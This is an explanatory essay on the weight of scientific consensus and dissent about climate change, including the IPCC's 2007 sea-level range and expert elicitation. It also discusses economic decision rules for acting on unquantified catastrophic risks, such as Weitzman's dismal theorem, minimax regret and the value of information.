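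## How much weight do scientific agreement and dissent deserve?

Almost all climate scientists agree that people have caused most of the recent warming. They agree much less about how severe the warming could become, and the surveys behind the famous 97% figure didn't cover that question.

In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes classified the abstracts of 928 papers by whether they accepted that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. John Cook and colleagues did a much larger survey in 2013. *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (Lynas, Houlton and Perry, 2021) updated Cook's survey with a random sample from 88,125 newer papers.

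| Survey | Period | Abstracts | Took no position | Disagreed | Agreement among those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes | 1993–2003 | 928 | 25% | 0 | 100% |
| Cook and colleagues | 1991–2011 | 11,944 | 66% | 78 | 97.1% |
| Lynas and colleagues | 2012–2020 | 2,718 | 69% | 4 | 99.5% |

Estimates of scientific agreement depend on how one counts papers that don't mention the cause of climate change. Oreskes assumed that papers about its effects, or about ways to limit it, accepted that people cause it. Cook's team applied stricter rules to nearly the same papers and found that only 28% endorsed human causation, compared with Oreskes's 75%. Lynas and colleagues argue that climate scientists don't restate the cause in every paper, just as geologists don't restate their belief in plate tectonics. They get their highest figure, 99.85%, by counting every paper that doesn't object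 as agreeing (1 − 4/2,718).

The researchers also searched all 88,125 papers for words common in sceptical work, such as "cosmic" and "rays", to make sure they weren't missing dissent. They read the 1,000 papers most likely to be sceptical and found 28 that were. By any count, very few published papers dispute that humans are causing climate change.

Silence is reasonable evidence of agreement about something as widely discussed as the cause of warming, but it provides no evidence about an effect that most authors have never considered. For example, if a paper on wheat yields doesn't mention the break-up of cloud decks, that omission isn't evidence about whether they will break up.

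The surveys also can't separate moderate forecasts from extreme ones. They counted a paper as dissenting if it attributed less than half of the warming to people. Nicholas Lewis and Judith Curry's low estimate of climate sensitivity doesn't require a hidden natural cause of warming, so a paper reporting it could count as part of the consensus, as could one reporting a sensitivity of 5°C.

Scientists have no comparable consensus on abrupt changes. Stocker, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reflecting on the Science of Climate Tipping Points*, describe diverging views among scientists as well as the public, and want the IPCC to assess the subject jointly with its counterpart for biodiversity. They give the Atlantic overturning circulation as an example. Most models project that it won't collapse before 2100, but the IPCC has only medium confidence in this, because the models lack some processes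 and may make the circulation too stable.

### How many opinions are there?

Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century mathematical result, explains why agreement can be evidence. Suppose experts judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority of five experts will be right 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, the philosopher Boaz Miller notes that it is unclear when real experts meet the theorem's conditions, especially independence.

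Experts read the same papers, use related models and train each other's students, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors, ρ, measures how strongly. It is 0 if one expert's error gives no information about another's, and 1 if they always make the same error. If n experts estimate a quantity with errors of the same typical size σ, the variance of their average is:

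σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

For independent experts it would be σ²/n. The group is therefore worth this many independent experts:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 100 experts have a correlation of 0.2, the experts count as 100/20.8, or about five, independent experts. If each expert's estimate of climate sensitivity is typically off by 1°C, their average is typically off by 0.46°C, compared with 0.1°C if their errors were independent. Asking 900 more experts hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five. Dividing the original 100 into two groups that use unrelated evidence would help more. If the correlation is 0.2 within each group and zero between them, the 100 experts count as about nine.

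Nobody has measured how strongly climate scientists' errors are correlated, and the correlation must vary from one question to another. If all the experts omit the same feedback, their errors from that source have a correlation close to 1, and 100 experts provide about as much evidence as one. Their agreement on a forecast is then very weak evidence that nothing is missing from it.

When experts talk to each other, their errors can become more alike. Miller reports that in a computer simulation by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, scientists with weak opinions gave them up too early when others held strong opinions and news spread quickly. If the abandoned opinion was true, the community never found out.

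### Agreement that reflects knowledge

Experts may agree because they know the answer, but Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, lists three other possible explanations. They may be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped watch. They may share a bias or have misleading evidence. Or they may have decided to present a united front. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that concealed major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

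Miller thinks knowledge is the best explanation when a consensus meets three conditions, each of which is a matter of degree:

- The experts share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms.
- Different kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion.
- The people who agree are socially diverse, for instance in their politics and in who pays them.

The last condition is the most disputed. Miller imagines a consensus, supported by several kinds of study, that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. If tobacco companies had paid for all the studies, the conclusion could easily be false. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga replies that stricter methods for assessing evidence can control such biases, and that too much diversity can make them harder to control.

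Agreement that humans are causing warming rests on several kinds of evidence, including the measured heat trapped by carbon dioxide, the cooling stratosphere and the warming ocean. Cook's survey covered authors from 91 countries, although that doesn't show whether they differed in politics or funding. Claims about extreme outcomes have less varied support. For example, all the early projections of rapid ice-cliff collapse came from one model, so even unanimous belief in them would have rested on one kind of evidence.

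The philosopher Peter Vickers, in *What is future-proof science?* (2022), proposes a way to identify lasting scientific claims without judging the evidence. By his test, a claim will last if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a scientific fact. He says no claim meeting these criteria has ever been overturned.

Critics object that the argument relies too heavily on the word "diverse". Vickers excludes nineteenth-century physics, a possible counterexample, because nearly all physicists then were men, but he doesn't show that this made their perspectives too similar. A perfect record is also weaker evidence the shorter it is. If 30 independent claims have met the criteria and none has failed, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, because at that rate all 30 would survive about 5% of the time.

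The claim that humans are causing global warming plausibly passes Vickers's test. The claim that climate sensitivity is below 5°C surely doesn't, since the IPCC has only medium confidence in that limit. There is also no sign that 95% of climate scientists would call it a fact that their models include every large feedback.

### The ice flow missing from the 2007 range

A group that has to agree on a number may leave out whatever it can't agree on. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s. RealClimate pointed out at the time that the table's heading described this as a range "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

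Scientists had good reason to worry about those changes. In early 2002 a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up within about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it then flowed faster into the sea. Ice-sheet models could not reproduce the break-up or the acceleration.

As an example of the possible effect, the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) calculated that if ice flow sped up in proportion to global warming, the upper end of the projected range for sea-level rise would increase by 0.1 to 0.2 metres, to as much as 0.79 metres. But the IPCC said it understood the process too poorly to assess how likely this was or give a best estimate. It also warned that it couldn't exclude larger values, a caveat that GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* quotes beside its chart of the projections.

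Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that the drive for agreement had hidden the more extreme possibilities. The IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise was narrower than its 2001 range and had a lower upper end, although observations had just shown that the models were missing something. The summary for governments left West Antarctica out of its discussion of the more distant future, even though the ice there could raise sea level by about 5 metres. According to excerpts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, they saw the same problem in estimates of how much carbon a warmer world would release, because most models left out permafrost.

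Susan Solomon, who co-chaired the 2007 assessment, and other IPCC authors replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that the criticism was misleading, pointing to the written warnings in the summary. *Response* (2008), by Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, answered that people remember numbers in a prominent table and often ignore the qualifications, and that many were already citing 59 centimetres as the maximum without them.

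Both sides have a point. The IPCC had labelled its range correctly, and any number for ice flow would have been partly a guess. But leaving ice flow out of the range counted it as zero in the figure that most people used, and zero was among the least plausible values. Jessica O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer later used interviews and internal documents to trace how the IPCC decided not to give a prediction for West Antarctica. According to their summary, reproduced in Curry (2012), *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, an earlier consensus on the ice sheet broke down between the 2001 and 2007 reports.

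Oppenheimer's group compared the missing ice flow with the ozone hole. Chemists had known for years that reactions on particle surfaces might matter, but most discounted the idea and nearly all models left the reactions out. A few scientists were worried, but official assessments played down their concern. The ozone hole still came as a surprise, but the missing process was less of an unknown unknown than it looks in hindsight. Dissenters can suggest effects for forecasters to consider.

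### Asking the experts separately

Structured expert elicitation produces numbers without requiring experts to agree. Each expert gives a separate estimate, and the organisers combine them by a fixed rule. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used it in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* to address the question the IPCC had left open in 2007.

*Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) describes two-day workshops in the United States and Britain that brought together 22 glaciologists in 2018. For each ice sheet, the experts estimated future snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea. They gave a middle value for each quantity, a low value that they thought had only a 5% chance of being too high, and a high value that they thought had only a 5% chance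 of being too low.

The glaciologists also answered 16 questions about their field to which the organisers knew the answers. One or two of the 16 answers should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges. Each expert's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated person would do as badly by chance. An expert with one answer above their ranges, one below and the rest evenly split scores 0.99, and an expert with four above and four below scores about 0.001. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can do well by being vague. The final result used only experts with calibration scores above 0.01, and gave more weight to those who performed better.

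| Global warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets by 2100 | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Once the expansion of seawater and the melting of other glaciers were included, the experts' combined judgement implied at least a 5% chance that the total rise would exceed 2 metres in the warmer case. In 2007, the IPCC had said only that it couldn't exclude larger values.

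The upper figures depend partly on whether several extreme outcomes occur together. If fast ice flow and heavy melting in Greenland each have a 5% chance and are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. If heavy melting has a 50% chance whenever the ice flows fast, the chance of both is 2.5%, ten times as high. The organisers asked the experts directly about such links. A standard bell-curve model of correlation would have missed them at the extremes.

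The elicitation's main weakness is that experts who answer well about known quantities may not be good at predicting a collapse that nobody has seen. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* raises this problem. The experts' answers also aren't independent, so with a correlation of 0.2 between them, 22 glaciologists provide about as much information as four independent ones. They met two years after the first high projections of ice-cliff collapse and could all have taken those projections too seriously. Later modelling has made such a collapse less likely this century. The elicitation is better than leaving ice flow out, but its 5% summarizes informed opinion in 2018, and new evidence should change it.

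### Testing a dissenter's claim

James Hansen thinks the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity is much too low. In 2023 he and his colleagues put it at 4.8°C, plus or minus 1.2°C, and in 2025 at about 4.5°C. Lewis and Curry think the IPCC's estimate is too high. To judge any such claim, we can ask whether it comes with a mechanism, whether it makes predictions that could easily fail, and whether its authors correct their mistakes and are independent of people who gain from the answer.

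Hansen does offer a mechanism, arguing that pollution has hidden more greenhouse warming than most scientists think and that cleaner air is now revealing it. He also thinks the last ice age was about 7°C colder than the pre-industrial climate, compared with 5°C in Sherwood and colleagues' assessment. Vincent Cooper found that the pattern of ice-age cooling exaggerated the climate's response, which counts against Hansen's reading of that evidence. Lewis and Curry need no new mechanism because they work from the measured energy budget, but their result depends on a larger past forcing than others estimate.

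The two sides predict different rates of warming. In the earlier budget for the energy imbalance, greenhouse gases and cleaner air together increased the forcing by about 0.55 W/m² per decade. Multiplying each estimate of the warming at the time of doubling by that figure, and dividing by the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, gives the warming to expect now:

| Estimate | Sensitivity (°C) | Warming at the time of doubling (°C) | Expected warming per decade (°C) |
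|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Curry, 2018 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.19 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| Hansen, 2025 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.29 |

Zeke Hausfather estimates that human-caused warming is currently 0.27°C per decade, which is between the IPCC's and Hansen's predictions and well above the lowest prediction. But if cleaner air added 0.1 W/m² per decade more, the three predictions would be about 0.23, 0.30 and 0.35°C, and his estimate would fall between the lower two. Hansen believes that cleaner air has added more, so his forecast is higher than the table suggests. Until scientists measure the effect of aerosols better, the recent rate is weaker evidence for Hansen than it first seems.

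Hansen's older predictions have a mixed record. He correctly forecast the cooling after Mount Pinatubo, but his 1988 model warmed too fast. In 2007 he illustrated, but did not forecast, how the sea could rise by 5 metres this century if the ice sheets added 1 centimetre in 2005–2015 and the amount doubled every decade. The ice sheets added closer to 1 centimetre than 2 in the following decade, so the doubling has not started on that schedule. On the other side, Marcia Wyatt and Curry's idea that a slowdown in warming could last into the 2030s has done worse than any of Hansen's.

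Dissenters on both sides have corrected themselves. Hansen's 1988 model had a sensitivity of 4.2°C, and he then used a value near 3°C for many years before raising it again. Lewis raised his estimate from below 2°C to 2.2°C. He also improved the science by finding a statistical error in a prominent 2018 paper on ocean warming, which the journal *Nature* retracted the next year.

Independence is harder to judge. Hansen has campaigned against coal, and police have arrested him at protests. The 2025 Energy Department report is less independent still, since the energy secretary who chose its authors had run an oilfield services company. Such interests justify checking a claim more carefully, but they don't make it false.

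Hansen (2007) suspects that interests also favour caution. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen recalls that other scientists treated Mercer's critics as more authoritative, and that those who played down the dangers seemed to do better at winning research money. This is one person's impression, though it fits the argument that scientists err on the side of least drama.

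### The dissenters people remember

Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that continents move, is the standard example of a dissenter who was right. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* describes how a 1926 meeting of petroleum geologists seemed to settle the question against him in North America. Geologists accepted his idea only in the 1960s, after studying the sea floor, and can now measure the movement directly.

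Wegener would have done badly on the tests above. The forces he thought moved the continents were far too weak, and he believed that Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, when the real figure is centimetres. But he correctly concluded that continents move, mainly from matching rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic, so anyone who strictly required a mechanism would have rejected a true idea.

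His opponents' view is less of a problem for Vickers, who argues that it never met the 95% test. Geologists in Europe and the southern hemisphere were more receptive to the idea than Americans were, so anyone who looked beyond the United States could have seen that the question was still open.

Wegener's fame makes dissent look more reliable than it is. Miller writes that "for every Galileo, there are hundreds of misguided contrarians, forgotten by history". Suppose 1,000 scientists reject a well-supported view and ten of them are right. If people remember all ten, but only ten of the 990 who were wrong, half of the dissenters they remember will have been right, although only 1% of all the dissenters were.

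Good tests can identify dissenters worth hearing, even when few dissenters are right. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 dissenters are right, and 60% of the right ones pass a test, compared with 5% of the wrong ones. Then six right dissenters and about 50 wrong ones pass, so a dissenter who passes has about an 11% chance of being right, up from 1%. That is far too low to replace the consensus view, but high enough to affect a forecast.

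Suppose a forecaster gives 80% of the weight to the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity, 10% to Hansen's 2023 estimate and 10% to Lewis's 2022 estimate. The IPCC's range leaves about a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 5°C. On Hansen's figures the chance is about 37%, and on Lewis's it is close to zero. The weighted chance is:

0.8 × 5% + 0.1 × 37% + 0.1 × 0% = 7.7%

The chance of a value below 2°C rises by a similar amount, because Lewis puts it at about one in three. The centre of the forecast barely moves. Including both dissents therefore widens the range at each end, and a forecaster who cites only one will skew it. The weights are a matter of judgement and should be smaller if the IPCC had already allowed for the same arguments.

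### Can dissent harm science?

Some dissent wastes scientists' time or misleads the public, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can identify it reliably. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a test in 2015. According to Miller, they consider dissent from a hypothesis harmful to science if four things are all true:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
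- The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
- It tries to protect producers from risk at the public's expense.
- The risks to producers and to the public fall mostly on different people.

The hypothesis might be that continued emissions will cause dangerous warming. Energy companies lose money on unnecessary cuts if scientists wrongly accept it, and people on low-lying coasts lose their homes if scientists wrongly reject it. A badly conducted study would meet all four conditions if the researchers demanded near-certainty before any limit on emissions. Lewis's work on the energy budget would not meet them as long as it follows normal standards, even if its conclusion is wrong and energy companies welcome it.

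Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann are wary of attempts to single out bad dissent. They ask who should decide whether a dissenter's concerns are genuine, and when the scientific community may stop replying. They also argue that demanding unanimity before governments act gives the public a false picture of science, can silence legitimate critics and sets a standard that scientists can rarely meet. A single dissenter can block action if people believe it requires unanimity.

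Biddle and Leuschner's test is also limited because it works in only one direction. A careless study that exaggerated the danger could never count as harmful, because it would not be protecting producers. Yet false alarms also do harm, and they can make people ignore the next warning. The requirement to follow established standards could also exclude useful work on unlisted effects, since those standards come from problems scientists already know about.

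The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore suggest that scientists try to agree only that the community has given dissenters a proper hearing. The dissenters could then keep their views. A climate assessment could apply this by printing serious minority estimates beside the main range, with the reasons for not adopting them. In 2007, this would have put a figure for faster ice flow in the same table as the 59 centimetres.

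## When is an unquantified possibility large enough to act on?

A government may accept that a large undiscovered effect cannot be ruled out and still have to decide whether to pay for protection against it. The simplest rule compares the cost of a measure, C, with the loss it would prevent, L. On average the measure pays for itself if the probability p of the loss is high enough:

p > C/L

If a measure costs 0.1% of output and would prevent a loss of 50%, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss exceeds 0.1/50, or 1 in 500. A government only needs to know whether the probability is above that threshold, not its exact value. Most measures reduce a risk without removing it, which raises the threshold. If this one would prevent the loss in only one case out of ten, the probability would have to exceed 1 in 50.

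The rule also treats every pound as equally valuable, although people miss a pound more when they have little left. Economists allow for this with a utility function, which converts consumption into welfare. A standard one is −1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Losing half of consumption lowers utility from −1 to −2, a loss of 1, while paying 0.1% lowers it by about 0.001. The threshold is therefore 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 500. For larger losses the difference grows quickly:

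| Share of consumption lost | Threshold counting money | Threshold counting utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 900 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 990 | 1 in 99,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 999 | 1 in 1 million |

As the loss approaches 100%, the threshold for utility falls towards zero, and the measure is worth its cost however improbable the disaster is.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

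In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) generalized this into what he called the dismal theorem. He described the future by y, the natural logarithm of the ratio of future consumption to today's. If y is 0, consumption stays the same, and if y is −0.7, it roughly halves.

If y followed a bell curve and forecasters knew its spread, the expected loss would be finite. But they have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over every spread that fits those observations turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has fat tails. Far out in the tail, the probability falls in proportion to a power of y, such as 1/y¹⁰. More observations raise the power, but no finite number of them restores the bell curve.

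With the utility function −1/c, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c², which rises exponentially as y falls. Going from y = −10 to y = −20 divides the probability by about 1,000 but multiplies the value of an extra unit by about 485 million. The sum of probability times value over the whole tail is therefore infinite. A society that followed this calculation would give up almost everything it has for a little more future consumption.

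The infinite total comes from outcomes that make little sense. At y = −20, a person who now consumes $10,000 a year would consume two-thousandths of a cent a year. Weitzman set a floor under consumption, below which people die. He based it on how much people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, which suggests they value a life at very roughly 100 times a year's consumption. That puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. If the end of civilisation is ten times as bad per person as an individual death, the floor is about 0.1%.

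Weitzman replied to critics that a floor removes the infinity but leaves a result that depends on a number nobody knows. In the table above, cutting the floor from 1% to 0.1% lowers the threshold for the same measure from 1 in 99,000 to 1 in a million. If the measure would remove all existential risk from climate change, it would easily be worth the cost with either floor on Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000. It would be worth it only with the lower floor on Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000.

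### What remains of the theorem

William Nordhaus's first objection in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) was to the utility function, which implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 10⁻²⁰ or far smaller. Societies don't behave like that, and it is hard to see why they should. In the version published a year later, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he described the theorem as holding only under limited conditions.

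Nordhaus also criticised Weitzman's probabilities, which were a 5% chance of at least 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of at least 20°C within about two centuries of doubling greenhouse gases. Weitzman himself called these guesses wildly uncertain. He started from 22 studies of climate sensitivity, whose upper 5% limits averaged 7°C. Nordhaus pointed out that combining studies that are even partly independent should give a narrower range than the typical study has. Sherwood and colleagues later combined independent evidence and got an upper 5% limit of 4.7°C.

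His attempts to show that the tail is thin enough are less convincing. He used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice to argue that climate sensitivity can't exceed about 12°C, but that record mostly covers climates colder than today's. He also studied falls in output in 188 countries since 1950. Extreme falls were rare enough that the expected loss would be infinite only if people were more averse to risk than economists normally find. But a country in trouble can import food and borrow from other countries, which it couldn't rely on if they were all in trouble at once.

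Robert Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, showed that a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending once losses have a limit. He compared two forecasts that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C of warming. The fat-tailed one gives a 4.1% chance of more than 10°C, and the thin-tailed one 0.7%. In his simple model, 10°C of warming destroys 91% of consumption. He then assumed that an extra unit of consumption stops becoming more valuable beyond a certain temperature. His formulas give these expected values for an extra unit, where 1 is its value today:

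| Temperature at which the value stops rising | Thin-tailed forecast | Fat-tailed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a limit at 5°C, the thin-tailed forecast gives the stronger reason to act because it assigns a higher probability to moderate warming. It puts the chance of more than 2°C at 36%, compared with 23% in the fat-tailed forecast.

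Pindyck adds that climate change is one of several possible catastrophes. If there were twelve, and spending 10% of output to prevent each one seemed worthwhile on its own, preventing all twelve would cost 120% of output. A government therefore can't apply the threshold to each danger separately.

Millner (2013) reviews the debate in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* and finds that only the criticism of the utility function holds up. Some economists had argued that an infinite value for the *next* unit of saving doesn't mean that people should save everything. If a government could store food with certainty, the first sacks would guarantee that nobody starved, and further sacks would be worth much less. Millner accepts this but argues that emission cuts offer no such guarantee, since catastrophic warming might happen anyway.

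Other critics argued that warming by any given date has a physical limit, because a very sensitive climate takes longer to warm. Millner thinks this is probably right, but a limit on temperature doesn't limit the loss. With the usual damage formulas, some consumption remains at any temperature, even if the average air temperature was high enough to boil blood.

If utility has a lower limit, by contrast, the expected loss is finite, and sufficiently small probabilities cannot change which policy is best. How small they have to be depends on where the limit is. Setting that limit means deciding how bad the end of civilisation would be, including whether to count the people who would never be born. Millner sees this as an ethical question that can't be answered with mathematics.

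So the theorem doesn't show that societies should pay any price to avoid an unknown disaster. But Weitzman's more modest point, that a cost-benefit analysis can give the wrong answer if it leaves out the extremes, still holds. Nordhaus suggests a practical test, using the example of building near an earthquake fault. Planners work out how far from the fault to build if they ignore all earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years, then repeat this for one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. If the distance levels off, they can stop. If it keeps growing, the decision depends on the rarest earthquakes, the part of the forecast they know least about.

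### Choosing without a single probability

The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern told The Intercept that nobody should act as if the probabilities of extreme climate events were known. Several decision rules don't require them. In this invented example, a government chooses between three levels of emission cuts. The costs include both the cuts and the damage from warming, as a percentage of one year's output:

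| Choice | Cost if warming is as forecast | Cost if an undiscovered effect amplifies it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cuts | 3 | 30 | 20 |
| Medium cuts | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Deep cuts | 9 | 10 | 6 |

If the government had a probability for the undiscovered effect, it could compare average costs. Small cuts are cheapest if the probability is below 12%, medium cuts if it is between 12% and 44%, and deep cuts if it is higher. But suppose the probability can only be narrowed to between 4.5% and 14.5%, like the earlier interval for warming above 3.5°C. The 12% threshold falls inside that interval, so the government can't choose between small and medium cuts by comparing average costs.

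A government that wanted the least bad worst case would choose deep cuts, which never cost more than 10%. The minimax regret rule is less cautious. Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost in the same circumstances. If the government makes small cuts and the effect turns out to be real, it pays 30% when it could have paid 10%, a regret of 20 percentage points. Under this rule it would choose medium cuts, which have the smallest maximum regret, at 5 points.

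A robust choice gives acceptable results across all the outcomes considered, even if it isn't the best in any of them. If the government can bear at most 15%, small cuts aren't robust, but medium and deep cuts are. Medium cuts cost less than deep cuts if warming is as forecast.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that the government doesn't take can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone adds a crash programme that costs 14% if warming is as forecast and 5% if the effect is real. The maximum regrets become 25 for small cuts, 10 for medium cuts, 6 for deep cuts and 11 for the crash programme, so the choice under minimax regret changes from medium cuts to deep ones. Under the worst-case rule, anyone can change the answer by inventing a worse outcome.

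All the rules also depend on which outcomes people include. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, warn against dismissing a severe outcome for its low probability when that probability is based on weak knowledge. They also argue that adding an "other" category doesn't by itself prevent surprises, and that assessors should try to work out what might be in it.

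Participants in one experiment estimated extreme outcomes of either the coronavirus pandemic or the British housing market. Those asked for "surprising" values gave more extreme answers than those asked for "plausible" or "probable" values, two groups whose answers hardly differed. A change of wording can therefore widen the range that planners consider, but the experiment doesn't show that the wider range is more accurate.

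### What it is worth to find out

A government can also pay for research before it chooses. Research is valuable if it might change the decision, and its value depends on how likely a surprise is. Suppose the government in the example thinks the undiscovered effect has a 1% chance of existing. Without research, it would make small cuts, at an average cost of 3.27% of output. If it could first learn whether the effect exists, it would make small cuts 99% of the time and deep cuts 1% of the time, at an average cost of 3.07%. The information is therefore worth the difference, 0.2% of output. If the chance of the effect is 10%, the same information is worth 2%.

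Forecasters who underestimate the chance of a surprise will therefore often undervalue research. Hammitt and Shlyakhter measured how large this mistake can be, using 382 official forecasts of American energy use in 1990. They assumed that the loss from an error grows with the square of its size. Perfect information would have been worth 1 unit per forecast if the forecasters' stated ranges had been right and errors had followed a bell curve. Based on the actual errors, it was worth 668 units.

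Most of that value came from 67 forecasts that missed by more than ten of their stated standard deviations. Without them, the value was 15. Hammitt and Shlyakhter designed a fat-tailed distribution to allow for surprises, but it gave 14.6 for the full set, so even forecasters who used it would have greatly undervalued the information.

They didn't calculate a value for climate research, and 668 would be a poor guess, because forecasts of energy use have been much less reliable than physical measurements. Judging by the record of those measurements, a climate sensitivity above 6°C might be about four times as likely as the 2020 assessment implies. If research would change policy only by revealing a sensitivity that high, it would be worth about four times as much as under the assessment's probabilities.

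More uncertainty doesn't always make information more valuable. If the undiscovered effect were 90% likely, the government would already be making deep cuts, and learning the truth would be worth only 0.6%. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give a similar example in which overconfidence makes research look more valuable than it is, because the current choice already works well in almost every case.

The value of a study also depends on how much it can find out. Hammitt and Shlyakhter considered a solvent once used to decaffeinate coffee. Scientists were much less certain how strongly it caused cancer than how much of it remained in the coffee. Yet measuring the amount in the coffee was worth about 100 times as much as further research on the solvent's potency, because researchers could measure the amount far more accurately than the potency.

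These considerations favour keeping the satellite record of the Earth's energy imbalance unbroken, because a gap would be hard to repair. The satellites measure the combined effect of all feedbacks, so they could reveal one that nobody had thought to look for.

Even a small chance that the satellite record changes the decision can justify the cost of continuing it. Suppose avoiding a gap costs $1 billion, or roughly 0.001% of a year's world output. In the example, discovering the amplifying effect in time lets the government switch from small to deep cuts, which saves 20% of a year's output. The spending is worthwhile if the chance that the effect both exists and is found by the satellites in time to change the decision is above 0.001/20, or 1 in 20,000. If the effect has a 1% chance of existing, the chance that the satellites change the decision when it does exist only has to be above 1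 in 200.

That chance could still be too low to justify the satellites. Ocean measurements might reveal the same effect without them, governments might ignore the warning, or the effect might begin only after it is too late to change course. But none of these problems obviously pushes the chance below 1 in 200, and the case for the satellites doesn't depend on an undiscovered effect being likely.

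### Unknown effects on both sides

The main objection to acting on unknown effects is that every action has them, including the actions meant to prevent them. Refrigerator manufacturers adopted CFCs in the 1930s because they were much safer to handle than the toxic or flammable gases used earlier, and nobody knew CFCs would destroy ozone. Emission cuts could also have unknown effects, and so could solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the stratosphere.

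The threshold rule therefore has to compare two probabilities. If p₁ is the chance of a disastrous unknown effect without the measure, and p₂ is the chance of an equally bad one because of it, the measure is worthwhile if:

p₁ − p₂ > C/L

The threshold in the first example was 1 in 500. If p₁ is 1 in 100 and p₂ is 1 in 200, the difference is 1 in 200, so the measure passes. If p₂ is 1 in 110, the difference is only about 1 in 1,100, and the measure fails. Unknown dangers therefore justify a measure only if there is a reason to expect substantially more danger on one side.

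In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) compared modern carbon dioxide levels with the record of the previous 800,000 years. In that record, carbon dioxide stayed roughly between 180 and 280 ppm and never exceeded 300, but it is now above 420. It never rose by more than 25 ppm in any 1,000 years of the record, but it now rises by about that much every ten years. Weitzman concluded that the world was entering "uncharted territory", though he acknowledged that he had concentrated on what might go wrong instead of what might go right.

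There is good reason to expect more surprises as the climate leaves its familiar range, because forecasters have less evidence about conditions outside it. That doesn't show the surprises will add to the warming. The case for expecting them to cause harm is somewhat stronger, because people have built for the climate they know.

How unfamiliar the new conditions are depends on the period one compares them with. Carbon dioxide levels were far higher in the Eocene, and life flourished. But no human societies existed then, and carbon dioxide probably never rose as fast as it is rising now. Modern life also includes many conditions that no earlier society experienced, such as electricity and cities of 20 million people, and most of them haven't led to disaster. Thorstad's objection to unsupported probabilities still applies, because knowing that conditions are outside the familiar range doesn't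 give us a figure for p₁.

The comparison mostly favours cutting emissions. Cuts would keep carbon dioxide closer to levels that people have already lived with, so their unknown effects on the climate should be smaller than those of continued emissions. The economic risks are less clear, because no large modern economy has run almost entirely without fossil fuels, and a very rapid change could cause shortages or political conflict that nobody has foreseen. A gradual change is safer in this respect, because governments can notice problems and adjust, but it leaves more carbon dioxide in the air.

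Solar geoengineering is harder to judge by this test. It would bring the global temperature back towards its familiar range, but through an unfamiliar combination of high carbon dioxide and dimmer sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo provides some evidence, because its haze cooled the world without causing a global disaster, though it also increased ozone loss. But that haze cleared within a few years, whereas geoengineering might have to continue for many decades, and stopping it suddenly would let the suppressed warming return quickly. So Weitzman's reason for cutting emissions is also a reason for caution about maintaining a haze for decades.
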